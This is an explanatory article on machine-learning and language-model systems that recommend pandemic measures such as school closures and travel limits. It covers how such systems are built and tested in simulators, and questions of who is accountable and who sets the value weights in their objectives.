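# Automated pandemic policy recommendation: accountability, governance and over-reliance

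## Pandemic measures, models and the people who decide

Automated pandemic policy recommendation uses machine learning to propose public measures against an epidemic, such as closing schools, limiting the size of gatherings or restricting travel from a neighbouring region. A system that does this, here called a recommender, bases its proposals on figures such as new cases and hospital admissions. Researchers have trained and tested almost all recommenders in simulators, which are computer models of an epidemic. The legal power to act remains with elected officials and health authorities.

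Non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) are measures other than drugs and vaccines that are meant to reduce transmission during an outbreak. *Executive Summary to the Royal Society report* (Walport, 2023) sorts those used in the COVID-19 pandemic into six groups: masks; social distancing, from limits on gatherings to stay-at-home orders; testing, tracing and isolation; border controls; environmental controls such as ventilation; and public communication. For most of the pandemic's first year, governments had only NPIs to slow the virus.

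### Costly measures, chosen early

NPIs are contested because many work by stopping ordinary activities. Stay-at-home orders confine people who are mostly healthy, school closures deprive children of lessons and parents of working hours, and closed restaurants earn nothing. These harms also fall unevenly. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* (2025), restrictions harmed vulnerable and disadvantaged people in ways that governments could have foreseen and did not adequately consider. Walport's summary does not cover such harms because the Royal Society asked its reviewers only about transmission.

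Even on transmission, the evidence is weaker than the scale of the measures would suggest. Walport explains that researchers ran few controlled trials because governments had to act before anyone could design one, they imposed measures nationally and in bundles, and ready-made trial protocols existed for drugs but not for social measures. He still concludes from observational studies that packages of NPIs reduced transmission in some countries, and that social distancing measures were the most effective group. The rapid review *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* is more cautious. It draws on 85 modelling studies, nine observational studies and only three in which researchers tested an intervention, and the reviewers had low certainty in the protective effect of both lockdown and school measures. The two assessments are compatible, because it is easier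 to know that a package worked than which part of it did. But an automated system that has to choose between closing schools and limiting gatherings needs an estimate of each measure's effect.

Non-pharmaceutical interventions work best when cases are few, as Walport notes, but officials also know least at that stage. In early 2020 Britain had too little testing to see how far the virus had spread, and by 13 March it was clear that true cases were several times higher than earlier estimates. The government issued advice on distancing on 16 March and imposed a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and cites a modelling estimate that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July.

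### The SEIR model and the reproduction number

Modellers often study such questions with the SEIR model, which sorts a population into four groups: susceptible people, who can catch the disease; exposed people, who have caught it but cannot yet pass it on; infectious people; and recovered people, whom the model treats as immune. Everyone moves in one direction, from each group to the next, at these rates:

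$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta\frac{SI}{N},\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=\beta\frac{SI}{N}-\frac{E}{L},\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{E}{L}-\frac{I}{D},\qquad \frac{d\,\mathrm{Rec}}{dt}=\frac{I}{D}$$

Here $S$, $E$, $I$ and $\mathrm{Rec}$ are the numbers of people in the four groups, and $N$ is the total population. $L$ is the average number of days between catching the disease and becoming infectious, and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The transmission rate $\beta$ is the number of people one infectious person would infect each day if everyone else were susceptible.

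The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. In this model an infectious person infects $\beta S/N$ people a day for $D$ days, so

$$R=\beta D\,\frac{S}{N}.$$

An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026), in *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, simulate a city of one million people with $\beta=0.2$ a day, $L=4$ and $D=10$, so R starts at 2. The equations then imply that cases double roughly every eleven days and that the epidemic grows by about half during a week's delay.

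R can fall to 1 in this city in several ways. The disease can spread until half the population is no longer susceptible. The government can also restrict business. The model multiplies $\beta$ by $1-0.8G$, where $G$ runs from 0 (fully open) to 1 (fully closed), so at the start of the epidemic R drops below 1 once $G$ passes 0.625. People can also become more careful on their own. In a second version of the model, $\beta$ also falls as reported cases rise, and 2,000 cases a day are enough to halve transmission without any government order. That caution fades when cases decline, and the epidemic can return. Voluntary caution also means that an analyst who sees transmission drop after a real lockdown cannot easily tell how much of the drop came from the order and how much from fear.

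Published estimates of how well these measures work leave modellers with considerable uncertainty. *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* reproduces figures from Brauner and colleagues, who estimated that limiting gatherings to ten people cut R by 42% (95% interval 29% to 54%) and that closing schools and universities cut it by 38% (16% to 54%). If R starts at 2 and the two effects multiply, the central estimates reduce it to about 0.7 and the epidemic shrinks. At the weak end of both intervals, R stays near 1.2 and the epidemic keeps growing despite both measures. Other studies in the same review found little or no extra benefit from the strictest measures.

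### Forecast, projection, recommendation, decision

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, taking into account everything known, including how people and governments are likely to behave. A projection is a statement of what would happen under a given measure or set of circumstances. The *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* draws the line in just this way, and adds that forecasts usually cover shorter periods, because behaviour and new variants soon become too uncertain. "Hospital admissions will rise by a fifth next week" is a forecast. "If schools close on Monday, admissions will peak in three weeks" is a projection, and it usually comes, as *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* points out, without any estimate of how likely the condition is. (Usage varies. In the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, "projection"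 means carrying present conditions forward unchanged, and the what-if kind is a "scenario".)

The difference matters when judging whether the modellers were right. In 2020 a team at Imperial College London projected that millions would die in Britain and the United States without social distancing. Both countries then acted, and deaths differed from the worst case. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* treats this as normal for a projection, because the condition of no action did not hold. However, this means that nobody can check such a projection directly against events. The same is true of the Inquiry's figure of 23,000 deaths, which is a projection about a lockdown that did not happen.

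A recommendation is a statement of what to do, such as "close the schools on Monday". A projection alone cannot produce one, because somebody has to judge how many weeks of schooling a given reduction in admissions is worth. In a recommender, that judgement is in the formula its developers train it on. A decision is an act with legal force, such as an order closing the schools, made by a person or body with the power to do so. Britain's lockdown of 23 March 2020 was a decision in this sense, but its advice of 16 March was not. The public could not always tell advice from law, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that this confusion undermined trust and compliance, and in some cases made police enforcement practically impossible or legally uncertain.

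### The chain from data to order

Many people help turn test results into a decision such as closing schools. Laboratories, hospitals and statistical offices supply the data. Modellers use it to produce forecasts and projections, increasingly with software that others may have written. A health agency interprets the results and runs much of the response, scientific advisers present the evidence to ministers, and an elected official decides. Courts can review the decision afterwards. Whether the public complies affects the following week's data.

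Britain's version of this chain is unusually well documented. *Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett, 2025), the full report of the Inquiry Hallett chaired, describes how a modelling group called SPI-M-O fed into the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022 and drew on more than 350 scientists. Its chairs, the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, advised the prime minister. Formally, SPI-M-O covered only epidemiology and did not suggest policy, while SAGE offered a scientific consensus and did not formulate policy. In practice the separation was less clear, since the Inquiry also found that all four UK governments had "clear and compelling advice" to impose the March lockdown. Still, an automated recommender would routinely turn an epidemiological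 picture into a proposed measure, a task this system assigned to ministers and their officials.

The process of turning scientific advice into policy also had faults that involved no algorithm. According to Vallance's evidence to Hallett, it was unclear between March and May 2020 how scientific advice reached the ministerial groups that ran parts of the response. One of the modelling group's chairs described its links with the behavioural scientists as "non-existent" at first. Scotland's first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, set up a separate advisory group partly because her ministers could not question SAGE's scientists directly. In Northern Ireland, the chief medical officer advised ministers while holding policy responsibilities inside the health department. Hallett found it difficult to see how his advice could be free of the department's position and interests, and recommends making the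 post an independent advisory one. The Inquiry also found that SAGE's advice suffered because the UK government had not clearly stated its objectives. In its 2026 response, the UK government accepted that there had been a failure to turn scientific advice into coherent policy "in a transparent, methodical way". An automated recommender added to this process would be subject to the same faults, and a commercial one would also involve a supplier whom voters did not choose.

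### Why elected officials take over

Health officials make most public-health decisions in ordinary times, but in large emergencies the decisions move up to elected officials. *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making* (Campbell, Oyefolu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons from the United States. Elected officials are politically responsible for the outcome, and sometimes only they hold the necessary powers, as when a governor declares an emergency in order to move funds or suspend a law. A companion paper from the same Johns Hopkins group, *Impact, use, and implications of artificial intelligence in public health decision making* (Campbell, Goodtree and colleagues, 2026), adds that the decisions involve social and economic matters as well as health, and that leaders who expect personal blame want personal control.

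The people who end up deciding therefore often have no training in public health. At the start they have very little information, and many people are demanding action at once. A clear recommendation from a machine would be most welcome at that point, and also hardest to check. The shift also does not always bring in more elected people. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the UK Cabinet was often sidelined and that a small group of ministers held authority in Scotland, whereas the Welsh Cabinet was fully involved.

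### How far AI is in use

Published evidence of AI in public-health practice is thin. Harrison, Tatton and colleagues (October 2026) mapped the existing research in a scoping review, *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice*. They screened 5,400 records for reports of AI tools that public-health bodies had used in settings relevant to high-income countries, and found eight. Three were about chatbots, two about symptom checkers, two about software for sifting research papers, and one about a forecast of winter demand for children's care in England. The forecast predicted the peak in emergency visits for one illness but, amid unprecedented demand, could not predict the peak in calls about coughs until more data had come in. The tools described in three of the eight reports have since gone offline.

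However, the review excludes outbreaks. Harrison and colleagues narrowed its scope before they ran their search because, they said, others had already researched AI in outbreaks extensively. The work they cite for this reviews methods for diagnosis and prediction, not use by governments. Their count shows how little agencies have published about AI even in their routine work, but it cannot establish how often officials use AI in an epidemic.

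Two other reviews come closer. The scoping review by Campbell and colleagues did include emergencies, and from 13,239 records it kept seven studies, all about COVID-19. Analysts in Malaysia used machine learning to predict case numbers, officials in Chile had a dashboard built on learned models, and a phone app in Saudi Arabia monitored movement during quarantine. Several of the studies give little detail on how the output changed any policy, and none of the seven systems, as the review describes them, had learned a rule for choosing NPIs. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Infectious Diseases* (Rajamani, 2025) found ten studies of real-world use among 600, for purposes such as screening, vaccination and outbreak detection. It excluded work done only in simulation, and few recommenders have gone beyond simulation.

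None of the three searches extends past July 2025, and Campbell and colleagues warn that governments may be using AI without documenting it. An official can ask a general-purpose chatbot about school closures and leave no trace in the literature. The absence of a published case is therefore weak evidence that nobody has relied on AI advice, but it does mean nobody has shown how well that advice works.

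Any government considering a recommender faces three questions. The first is whether the official, the agency, the advisers or the supplier is accountable if an official closes schools on the tool's recommendation and the closure does harm. The second is whether modellers, advisers or ministers should use the tool. The third is how far anyone should rely on a decision rule that researchers have tested only on simulated epidemics.

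## How a learned system arrives at a recommendation

How much an official should rely on a recommender system depends partly on how it turns recent figures into a recommendation such as closing schools. The three main methods developers have used are reinforcement learning, evolutionary search, and language models prompted to act as policymakers. Whatever the method, people make decisions that the recommendation doesn't show: which figures the system receives, which measures it may propose, what counts as a good result, and which epidemic model it uses in place of a real epidemic.

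### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a decision rule by trial and error. At each step it receives a description of the situation (the state), takes one of a fixed set of actions, and receives a score (the reward). An algorithm then adjusts the rule so that actions that led to high total scores become more likely. Developers use a simulator because learning takes many trials, most with bad results, and nobody could run them on a real population.

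Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*, built an early example. Unlike the SEIR model, their simulator follows individual people, 1,000 of them in a small town. Each person has an age, a household and a daily schedule, and moves hour by hour between home, work or school, shops and a hair salon. The hospital has room for ten patients. A susceptible person's chance of infection on a given day depends on that day's contacts with infectious people:

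$$P=1-\prod_{k}(1-a_k)$$

Here $a_k$ is the chance that contact $k$ passes on the virus, which averages 3%. Ten such contacts in a day give a 26% chance of infection. Closing a type of building changes who meets whom, which changes the epidemic.

At the end of each simulated day, the decision rule receives test results, hospital numbers and the current level of restrictions. It does not receive the true number of infections, because a real government would not have it. The rule then raises or lowers restrictions by one stage, or leaves them unchanged. The five stages run from 0 (no restrictions) to 4. Schools and hair salons close at stage 2, and offices and non-food shops close only at stage 4.

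Kompella and colleagues modelled these bundles on the ones real cities used, but the bundles limit what the system can find, so it can never recommend closing offices while schools stay open. An official who reads "move to stage 2" might take it as advice to close schools before offices, but the researchers set that order before training began.

The reward for each day is

$$r=-0.4\,\max\left(\frac{n-C}{C},\,0\right)-0.1\left(\frac{\text{stage}}{4}\right)^{1.5}$$

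where $n$ is the number of critically ill patients and $C$ is the hospital's capacity. The first term penalises an overfull hospital and the second penalises restrictions. (A further small penalty discourages frequent changes.) The researchers set the weights by hand. They call their conversion of stages into costs "arbitrary" and say that real policymakers would need to put in real economic costs.

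The algorithm trains two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the decision rule. The critic estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action, so the actor can learn that a closure today may prevent a full hospital in three weeks. The critic has access to the true number of infections during training but is not used afterwards. Each trial lasts 120 simulated days, and then the town resets. The algorithm discounts later rewards by 1% a day, so an overfull hospital 30 days away counts about a quarter less than one today. That discount is another human choice, and it affects how early the rule acts. Training took about four hours on a single processor core.

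The team then tested the learned rule on 30 simulated epidemics and compared it with strategies they had written by hand. The best handwritten strategy moved to stage 4 once ten people were infected, stayed there for 30 days, and then relaxed by one stage every ten days. The learned rule beat it on every measure the team compared. But the learned rule switched back and forth between stages 3 and 4 around day 40, which a real public would probably not tolerate. It still performed well when the team allowed a change only every three days, and did slightly worse when they allowed one only every week.

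Many of the numbers behind these results were guesses. Kompella and colleagues call their contact rates for schools, offices and shops "our best guess". They also disclose that they assumed people follow the rules 99% of the time, and that they tuned the infectiousness of the virus so that deaths in an unrestricted town peaked after about 30 days, as they had in Sweden. No real community had used the learned rule, and they say anyone who wanted to would first have to work with local experts to fit the simulator to local data.

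### Evolving a set of options

A hand-built simulator is only as accurate as the assumptions built into it. One alternative is to learn the model of the epidemic from records of what governments did and what happened next. Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues (2020) did this in the spring of 2020, in *From Prediction to Prescription*. Their method, evolutionary surrogate-assisted prescription, uses two neural networks. A predictor estimates how cases will develop under a given set of NPIs, and a prescriptor proposes the NPIs. The predictor is called the "surrogate" because it replaces the real world when the team tests a prescriptor.

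The team trained the predictor on daily case counts and on a University of Oxford database that grades government measures by strictness. They used eight kinds of NPI. School closing, for instance, runs from 0 (no measures) to 3 (all schools must close). From the previous 21 days of case growth and NPIs, the predictor estimates the ratio of one day's cases to the day before's:

$$\text{growth ratio}=(1-g)\times h$$

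Here $h$ is the growth that recent case numbers alone would suggest, and $g$, between 0 and 1, is the share of it that the NPIs remove. The team constrained $g$ so that it never falls when a measure becomes stricter. This is a sensible way to steady a model with only a few months of data, but it also prevents the system from detecting that a strict measure backfires, for example because people who can no longer meet in cafés meet in crowded homes instead.

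As a test, Miikkulainen and colleagues trained the predictor on data up to 6 May 2020 and had it predict the next two weeks in the 20 countries with the most cases. On average, it missed a country's two-week total by 42%, compared with 64% for a simple linear model.

Training the prescriptor is harder, because nobody knows the right answers and so there are no correct examples to learn from. The team used evolution instead:

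1. They created 250 small neural networks with random settings. Each takes 21 days of case growth and outputs a strictness level for each of the eight NPIs.
2. They ran every network against the predictor for 180 simulated days in 20 countries and recorded two numbers: the average daily cases and the average total strictness.
3. They kept the best networks, mixed the settings of pairs of them to make new ones, and added small random changes.
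4. They repeated this for 110 generations, which took about three days on one computer.

The process produces a set of prescriptors, known as a Pareto front. For each one, the search found no other network with both fewer cases and looser restrictions. The prescriptor at one end imposes every restriction, and the one at the other end lifts them all and lets cases rise sharply. For Italy on 18 May 2020, a prescriptor from the middle lifted most measures but kept schools and workplaces closed. An official then picks one prescriptor from the front. This is an advantage over a single trained rule like the one in Kompella's town, because the official can see the trade-off and has to choose.

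The choice covers only two numbers, though, and the team decided how to calculate both. Strictness is the unweighted sum of the levels, so limiting gatherings to ten people (level 4) counts as stricter than closing every school (level 3). Miikkulainen and colleagues concluded that school and workplace closures were the most important measures, since the prescriptors kept them longest. They attribute this to the long indoor contacts there, which is plausible. But the strictness score also gave school closures less weight than most parents would, which would have favoured keeping them.

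The list of measures had a similar effect. Some prescriptors alternated weekly between opening workplaces and partly closing them, which the team describe as a creative solution and the only one available. The system could not propose masks, better ventilation or outdoor lessons because those were not among its eight outputs.

The team also applied the method retrospectively. For Britain on 16 March 2020, one prescriptor recommended closing schools immediately, and the predictor then projected far fewer cases even without a full lockdown. However, the trained system did not exist in March 2020, and the uncertainty estimates for this example were unreliable. For Italy, the predictor greatly underestimated the number of cases under lockdown. The team suspect that Italians complied less at that stage than people did in the later data used to train the predictor.

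### The XPRIZE challenge and what came of it

The method soon had a much larger trial in the Pandemic Response Challenge, held in 2020 and 2021 by XPRIZE, which runs prize competitions. The challenge used the same division between predictors and prescriptors. Meyerson, Francon and colleagues (2024) describe it and their later work with the entries in *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise*. It drew 102 teams of epidemiologists, policy experts, data scientists and others from 23 countries. The teams submitted 169 prescriptors, which had to produce 90-day schedules of 12 NPIs for any of 235 countries, states and regions. A single region has about $10^{620}$ possible schedules, so no computer could check them all.

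The entries used techniques as different as hand-written rules and epidemiological models, so they could not simply be merged. Meyerson and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate each one, using 212,400 examples of its behaviour. They put the 169 imitations into the evolutionary process in place of random networks and ran the process ten times, for 100 generations each.

The combined prescriptors improved on about 75% of the best trade-offs among the imitations and also did better than prescriptors evolved from scratch. Some entries that scored poorly in the contest contributed a lot to the final set, which is a good argument for collecting many kinds of expertise. The researchers could also trace each final prescriptor through its ancestors to the original entries, so it is at least possible to identify the human sources of a recommendation.

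The claim that officials would use the results is weaker. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that a decision-maker with a fixed limit on strictness would pick one of the combined prescriptors almost 100% of the time. They conclude that decision-makers would be likely to adopt these policies, but no decision-maker took part in the study. The estimate assumes an official who cares only about predicted cases and total strictness, counts every measure as equally costly, and accepts the organisers' predictor as a fair way to evaluate both old and new entries. Many of the new schedules also change measures often. Portugal and France varied restrictions by day of the week for a time, so such schedules are possible, but they are harder for the public to follow than a steady rule.

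There is no good evidence that any government adopted a measure because one of these prescriptors proposed it. In 2020 Miikkulainen and colleagues wrote that their system was not yet part of decision-making. Meyerson and colleagues report that some XPRIZE teams were working with local governments to inform policy, and that the City of Los Angeles was a partner in the challenge. So officials had contact with the teams, and some may have used their work informally. But Meyerson and colleagues do not link any closure or reopening to a prescriptor's output, and they describe trials with real users as a critical step they had not yet taken.

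### An AI mayor

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, allow a quicker approach. A developer can describe the situation in ordinary words, ask the model what to do, and feed the answer into a simulator. The model needs no special training on epidemics. Developers make most of their choices in the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives.

Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan did this with the simulated city of one million people described earlier. They told a language model that it was Jennifer, the city's mayor. Each week for a simulated year, starting in week 6, the model received the latest case figure, last week's restriction level and records of five past weeks, which a program drew at random, weighted toward recent ones. The model then forecast cases with the city fully open, set business restrictions from 0 to 100%, forecast cases under that setting, and gave a one-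 or two-sentence explanation.

The researchers tested four versions of the mayor in two versions of the city, one with a public that adapts to rising cases and one without. The four versions were the basic mayor, a mayor whose prompt included a paragraph of epidemic theory, an average of ten mayors, and an average of ten mayors who all had the paragraph. The researchers ran each combination ten times. The table compares total cases over the year with those under the basic mayor.

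| Version of the mayor | Public does not adapt | Public adapts |
|---|---|---|
| With a paragraph of theory | About a third fewer | About a third fewer |
| Average of ten | About a third more | Slightly more |
| Average of ten, with the paragraph | About half as many | About a third fewer |

The paragraph explains in plain language that infections lead to more infections, that immunity slows the spread, and that restrictions reduce it. The mayor acted earlier with this paragraph added. This short text had a large effect, but it was also unusually good advice, because the researchers had written both the simulated city and the description of it. In the version where the public does not adapt, for example, the paragraph told the mayor that residents would comply with restrictions, and in the simulation they always did. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan acknowledge that real policymakers often receive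 conflicting or wrong expert advice.

The reason averaging made matters worse is less clear. The researchers suggest two explanations, which they did not test separately. One is that a single bad answer, such as lifting all restrictions, can spoil the average. Early in the epidemic, R falls below 1 only when restrictions exceed 62.5%, so if nine mayors choose 65% and one chooses zero, the average is 58.5% and the epidemic grows. But when one mayor decides alone, the same mistake lifts all restrictions for a week, which is worse. The other explanation, inertia, seems more promising. Last week's restriction level was the strongest predictor of this week's, so a city that started with weak measures tended to keep them.

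Anyone who saw only the mayor's decision would not know about several choices in the prompt. The prompt made keeping the city open the default and allowed restrictions only when case numbers "clearly justify them". It also mentioned, for comparison, that the city has 700 flu cases a week in flu season. According to the paper's equations, however, the figure given to the mayor as a week's cases was a daily average, so an outbreak of 4,900 cases a week would have appeared as 700, the same as ordinary flu. That may have made every version of the mayor slower to act.

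The written explanation does not solve this problem, because when ten mayors voted, the program averaged their numbers but kept only one mayor's reasoning. An official would have read a fluent justification for a restriction level that the mayor who wrote it might not have chosen.

These tests used OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, a small model. Far more capable models now exist, so its specific mistakes are a poor guide to what a current model would do. The flu comparison and the open-city default, however, are part of the prompt and would be there for any model.

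### One agent for each state

A model of a single jurisdiction leaves out the spread of disease across borders. In *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave each of several American states its own language-model agent and let the agents exchange messages about their outbreaks and plans. The simulator used real case and travel data from April to December 2020.

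In the main version of the experiment, the agents controlled only the timing of travel between states. Suppose 80,000 people would travel from one state to another over eight weeks. The receiving state's agent could not reduce that total, but it could admit 5,000 in the first week and 15,000 in the fourth instead of 10,000 every week. At one point, Mississippi's agent treated New Mexico and Virginia as high-risk and held back arrivals from both in the early weeks.

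Shi and colleagues report 39.0% fewer infections and 27.0% fewer deaths across states than actually occurred. In the five-state run they analyse most closely, the reductions were 25.7% and 34.0%. The agents also did better than a rule the researchers based on expert experience, while random changes to travel did worse than the real policies. These are large effects for a measure that leaves the number of travellers unchanged. The epidemic still grew, because the average R in the five states stayed above 1.

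The agents' prompts included the average daily travel from every other state over the coming weeks, which the researchers took from the historical record. No government has these figures in advance, and an official in June 2020 could only have guessed at July's travel. The simulation also assumed that travellers would keep to their weekly quotas, and the researchers did not say how a state would enforce them. Someone reading a recommendation to "admit fewer people from New Mexico this month" would not see that it depended on future travel data and on travellers keeping to their quotas.

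The agents could communicate, but this did not guarantee coordination either. In another version, each agent could halve arrivals from one state of its choice for two weeks, and the blocked travellers went elsewhere. Infections fell by more than half in Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, but rose by more than 10% in Arizona and Virginia. Travellers could not be diverted in the main version because the researchers had fixed the totals.

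### EpiWorld and its built-in rules

The most elaborate of these systems combines a language model with a learned predictor and constrains both with written public-health rules. In *EpiWorld*, Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on US state data to predict hospitalisations, cases and deaths under different NPIs. This network, which they call a world model, does the same job as Miikkulainen's predictor. A language-model agent proposes measures, and the world model predicts their effects.

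The agent uses protocol constraints, surveillance tools and adaptive lessons. Protocol constraints are fixed rules drawn from public-health guidance, such as a check that a measure is proportionate to the stage of the epidemic. Surveillance tools calculate quantities such as R and the expected load on hospitals. Adaptive lessons are adjustments that the system accumulates from its own simulated epidemics. After a batch of simulations, a separate program looks for mistakes such as acting late or allowing a rebound, and records a correction to the surveillance tools for use in similar situations. The lessons can change the agent's estimates but cannot loosen the constraints.

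Memon and colleagues report two headline results that are easy to confuse because they use different baselines. On data from the Omicron wave of early 2022, the full system cut projected hospitalisations over eight weeks by 59.3% compared with the policies that states followed. The same language model without tools or lessons cut them by 46.0%, and the best of three rival methods, a reinforcement-learning system, cut them by 37.5%. The second result, about 16%, is the average reduction from adding the tools and lessons to six language models, measured on an artificial COVID-19 data set. That reduction ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5 to 29.8% for GPT-4o.

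In the comparison of models, the full system ended with about half as many hospitalisations when it used the small open model Qwen2.5-7B as when it used GPT-5, which suggests that better language models may not give better epidemic advice. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, report that more capable models coordinated better. Neither study includes the strongest current models, so how much general ability helps with this task remains an open question.

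The lessons helped only in epidemics like the one that had produced them. Lessons from California and New York improved outcomes in other states during a similar outbreak. But lessons from the Omicron period, when stricter measures had brought little extra benefit, made the agent respond too weakly to a first wave in a population with no immunity, and outcomes became 12.1% worse. Somebody therefore has to judge which past epidemic the new one resembles, which is hardest at the start, when the recommendation matters most.

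The world model's inputs also include each state's age, poverty and health care access figures, its racial make-up, and its shares of Democratic and Republican voters. The racial and voting data may help to predict how people respond to restrictions. But using them means that two states with identical outbreaks could receive different recommendations partly because of how their residents voted.

The protocol constraints are the part of EpiWorld that most resembles a legal safeguard. Each constraint is a yes-or-no test $c_k$ on a proposed measure $a$, given the state of the epidemic $X$, and a measure is admissible only if it passes every test:

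$$\mathcal{A}=\{a : c_k(a,X)=1 \text{ for every } k\}$$

Memon and colleagues checked 2,640 decisions on the real American data. The constraints allowed nothing stronger than hand hygiene in 42% of them, mild measures in 21%, and closures in 37%. They never allowed a full stay-at-home order.

About 41% of the agent's proposals fell outside these limits. In nearly all of these cases, the agent kept masks and testing in place while a wave was declining and the limits had already tightened, which the researchers regard as almost harmless. They class the remaining cases, 2% of all proposals, as unsafe, and the system passes those to a human for approval. The limits therefore flag unsafe proposals but do not block them, so their usefulness depends on the person who reviews those proposals.

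Writing the rules down is still better than leaving them implicit in a reward formula, because a lawyer or health official can read them and object. But the recommendation does not include them. An official who receives the recommendation "masks and more testing" cannot tell whether a stay-at-home order would have done worse in the projections or whether the rules excluded it from the start.

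## The objective and the value judgements inside it

An official who could read all of EpiWorld's rules would still need to know how a good result is defined. Developers write this definition as the objective, the formula that a recommender learns to maximise or minimise. They call a plan "optimal" if it scored best on that formula among the plans the system evaluated. Somebody chose the formula, and a different choice can change the recommendation even if every forecast stays the same.

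Suppose a city is comparing three plans for the next few months. Stringency measures how strict the restrictions are, on a scale from 0 to 100. The system gives each plan a score, and lower is better:

$$\text{score}=\text{cases (thousands)}+w\times\text{stringency}$$

The weight $w$ is the number of extra cases, in thousands, that the city would accept to make its restrictions one point looser.

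| Plan | Cases (thousands) | Stringency | Score, $w=0.4$ | Score, $w=1$ | Score, $w=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 108 | 120 | **140** |
| B | 60 | 45 | 78 | **105** | 150 |
| C | 40 | 80 | **72** | 120 | 200 |

The best plan is C when $w$ is below about 0.57, B when it is between there and 1.6, and A when it is higher. A developer who sets $w$ to 0.5 will therefore recommend the strictest plan and one who sets it to 1.7 will recommend the loosest, although both agree completely about the epidemic.

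### What published objectives count

Published systems contain weights like this, sometimes under another name. Nguyen and Prokopenko (2022), in *A General Framework for Optimising Cost-Effectiveness of Pandemic Response*, trained a recommender on a simulated outbreak in an Australian town. Each week for 19 weeks, it set how much of the population should practise social distancing. Their objective is the net health benefit:

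$$\text{net health benefit}=\text{healthy years saved}-\frac{\text{economic cost}}{\text{price of a healthy year}}$$

The price is the most that society would pay to save one year of healthy life. If a week of restrictions costs \$1 million and saves 50 healthy years, its net benefit is −50 healthy years at a price of \$10,000 and +40 at \$100,000. The learned rule also changed with the price. When up to 70% of people could distance, it began near that maximum at both prices. By the end, it kept only 5% of people distancing at the lower price, but more than 20% at the higher one.

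Nguyen and Prokopenko nevertheless write that their approach "eliminates subjectivity in selecting feasible NPIs". They mean that the algorithm is not biased in advance towards any particular strategy, such as a short, sharp lockdown, and that is a fair point about the search. But setting the price still requires a judgement, and their results depend heavily on it.

Other systems, such as the one by Miikkulainen and colleagues, use stringency as a stand-in for economic cost to avoid setting a price. Stringency is easy to obtain, but it measures how strict the rules are, not what they cost. An order to close offices does much less damage in a city of software firms than in one where few people can work from home. A simple stringency score is also the same in the first week of a closure as in the tenth, when some businesses will have run out of savings. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology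 for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (2025) describes an objective in which the cost of a measure depends on how long it has lasted. The researchers arrived at it through simulations and discussions with experts, and they acknowledge that losses to society are inherently difficult to quantify.

Objectives account less well for schooling, mental health and liberty. A school closure adds the same amount to a stringency score whether or not pupils can learn at home. Nguyen and Prokopenko calculate lost healthy years from infections and deaths, so depression among isolated people does not lower the net health benefit in their calculation. Liberty is even harder to include, because people disagree about whether saving enough lives could justify restricting it. Someone who believes that the state may never confine healthy people wants a limit on what the system can propose, which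 no value of $w$ can express.

A total also hides who bears the burden. With $w$ at 1, plan B scores 105 whether its 60,000 cases fall evenly across the city or mostly on people in crowded housing. Developers could give each group $g$ its own weight, $v_g$:

$$\text{score}=\sum_g v_g\,(\text{cases}_g+w\times\text{burden}_g)$$

Here the burden is the harm the restrictions do to that group. Setting every $v_g$ to 1 treats a case as equally bad in every group. That choice may well be right, but some people would give more weight to groups that were already poorer or sicker.

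*Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Songserm, Pitakaso and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accounts for distribution when proposing how to divide a regional health budget in Thailand among nutrition, mental health, risky behaviour and accident prevention. One of its goals is to lower the Gini coefficient for health, a measure of inequality in which 0 means perfect equality. In simulation, the coefficient fell from 0.243 to 0.187. An NPI recommender could have a similar goal, but an official could not tell from a single number which group had lost out.

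### Who may set the weights

The argument against leaving these choices to developers runs as follows:

1. Setting a weight in the objective is a value judgement.
2. Value judgements about measures that the state imposes by force need public authority.
3. The developers of a recommender do not have that authority by themselves.
4. Developers should therefore not set the weights alone.

Data can show roughly how many cases a closure prevents, but not how many prevented cases would justify it. Pricing a healthy year also requires a value judgement, although an economist might argue that the price is a matter of fact because surveys and wages reveal what people will pay to reduce a risk. Richer people can pay more, so somebody has to decide whether their preferences should count for more.

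Bartl (2024), in *Social and Ethical Implications of Digital Crisis Technologies*, argues that values enter even earlier, when modellers decide what to leave out. Governments sometimes relied on fairly simple pandemic models that left out differences in people's social circumstances. A recommender trained on such a model could not take those differences into account, whatever its weights.

The reason for the second premise is that public-health orders bind people who disagree with them. A shopkeeper can ignore a bad film recommendation but not an order to close. Still, governments often let experts make choices that involve values, as when a regulator decides how much risk from a food additive is acceptable. The regulator usually has legal authority to decide, publishes its reasons and can be challenged in court. The premise therefore requires someone with public authority to authorise the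 weights, though a minister need not pick every number.

The third premise is the most open to dispute. If a government buys a recommender and keeps its default settings, the supplier could say that the government has authorised them. That defence is reasonable if officials knew what the settings were and what changing them would do, but poor if nobody outside the company had read the configuration file that set $w=0.5$.

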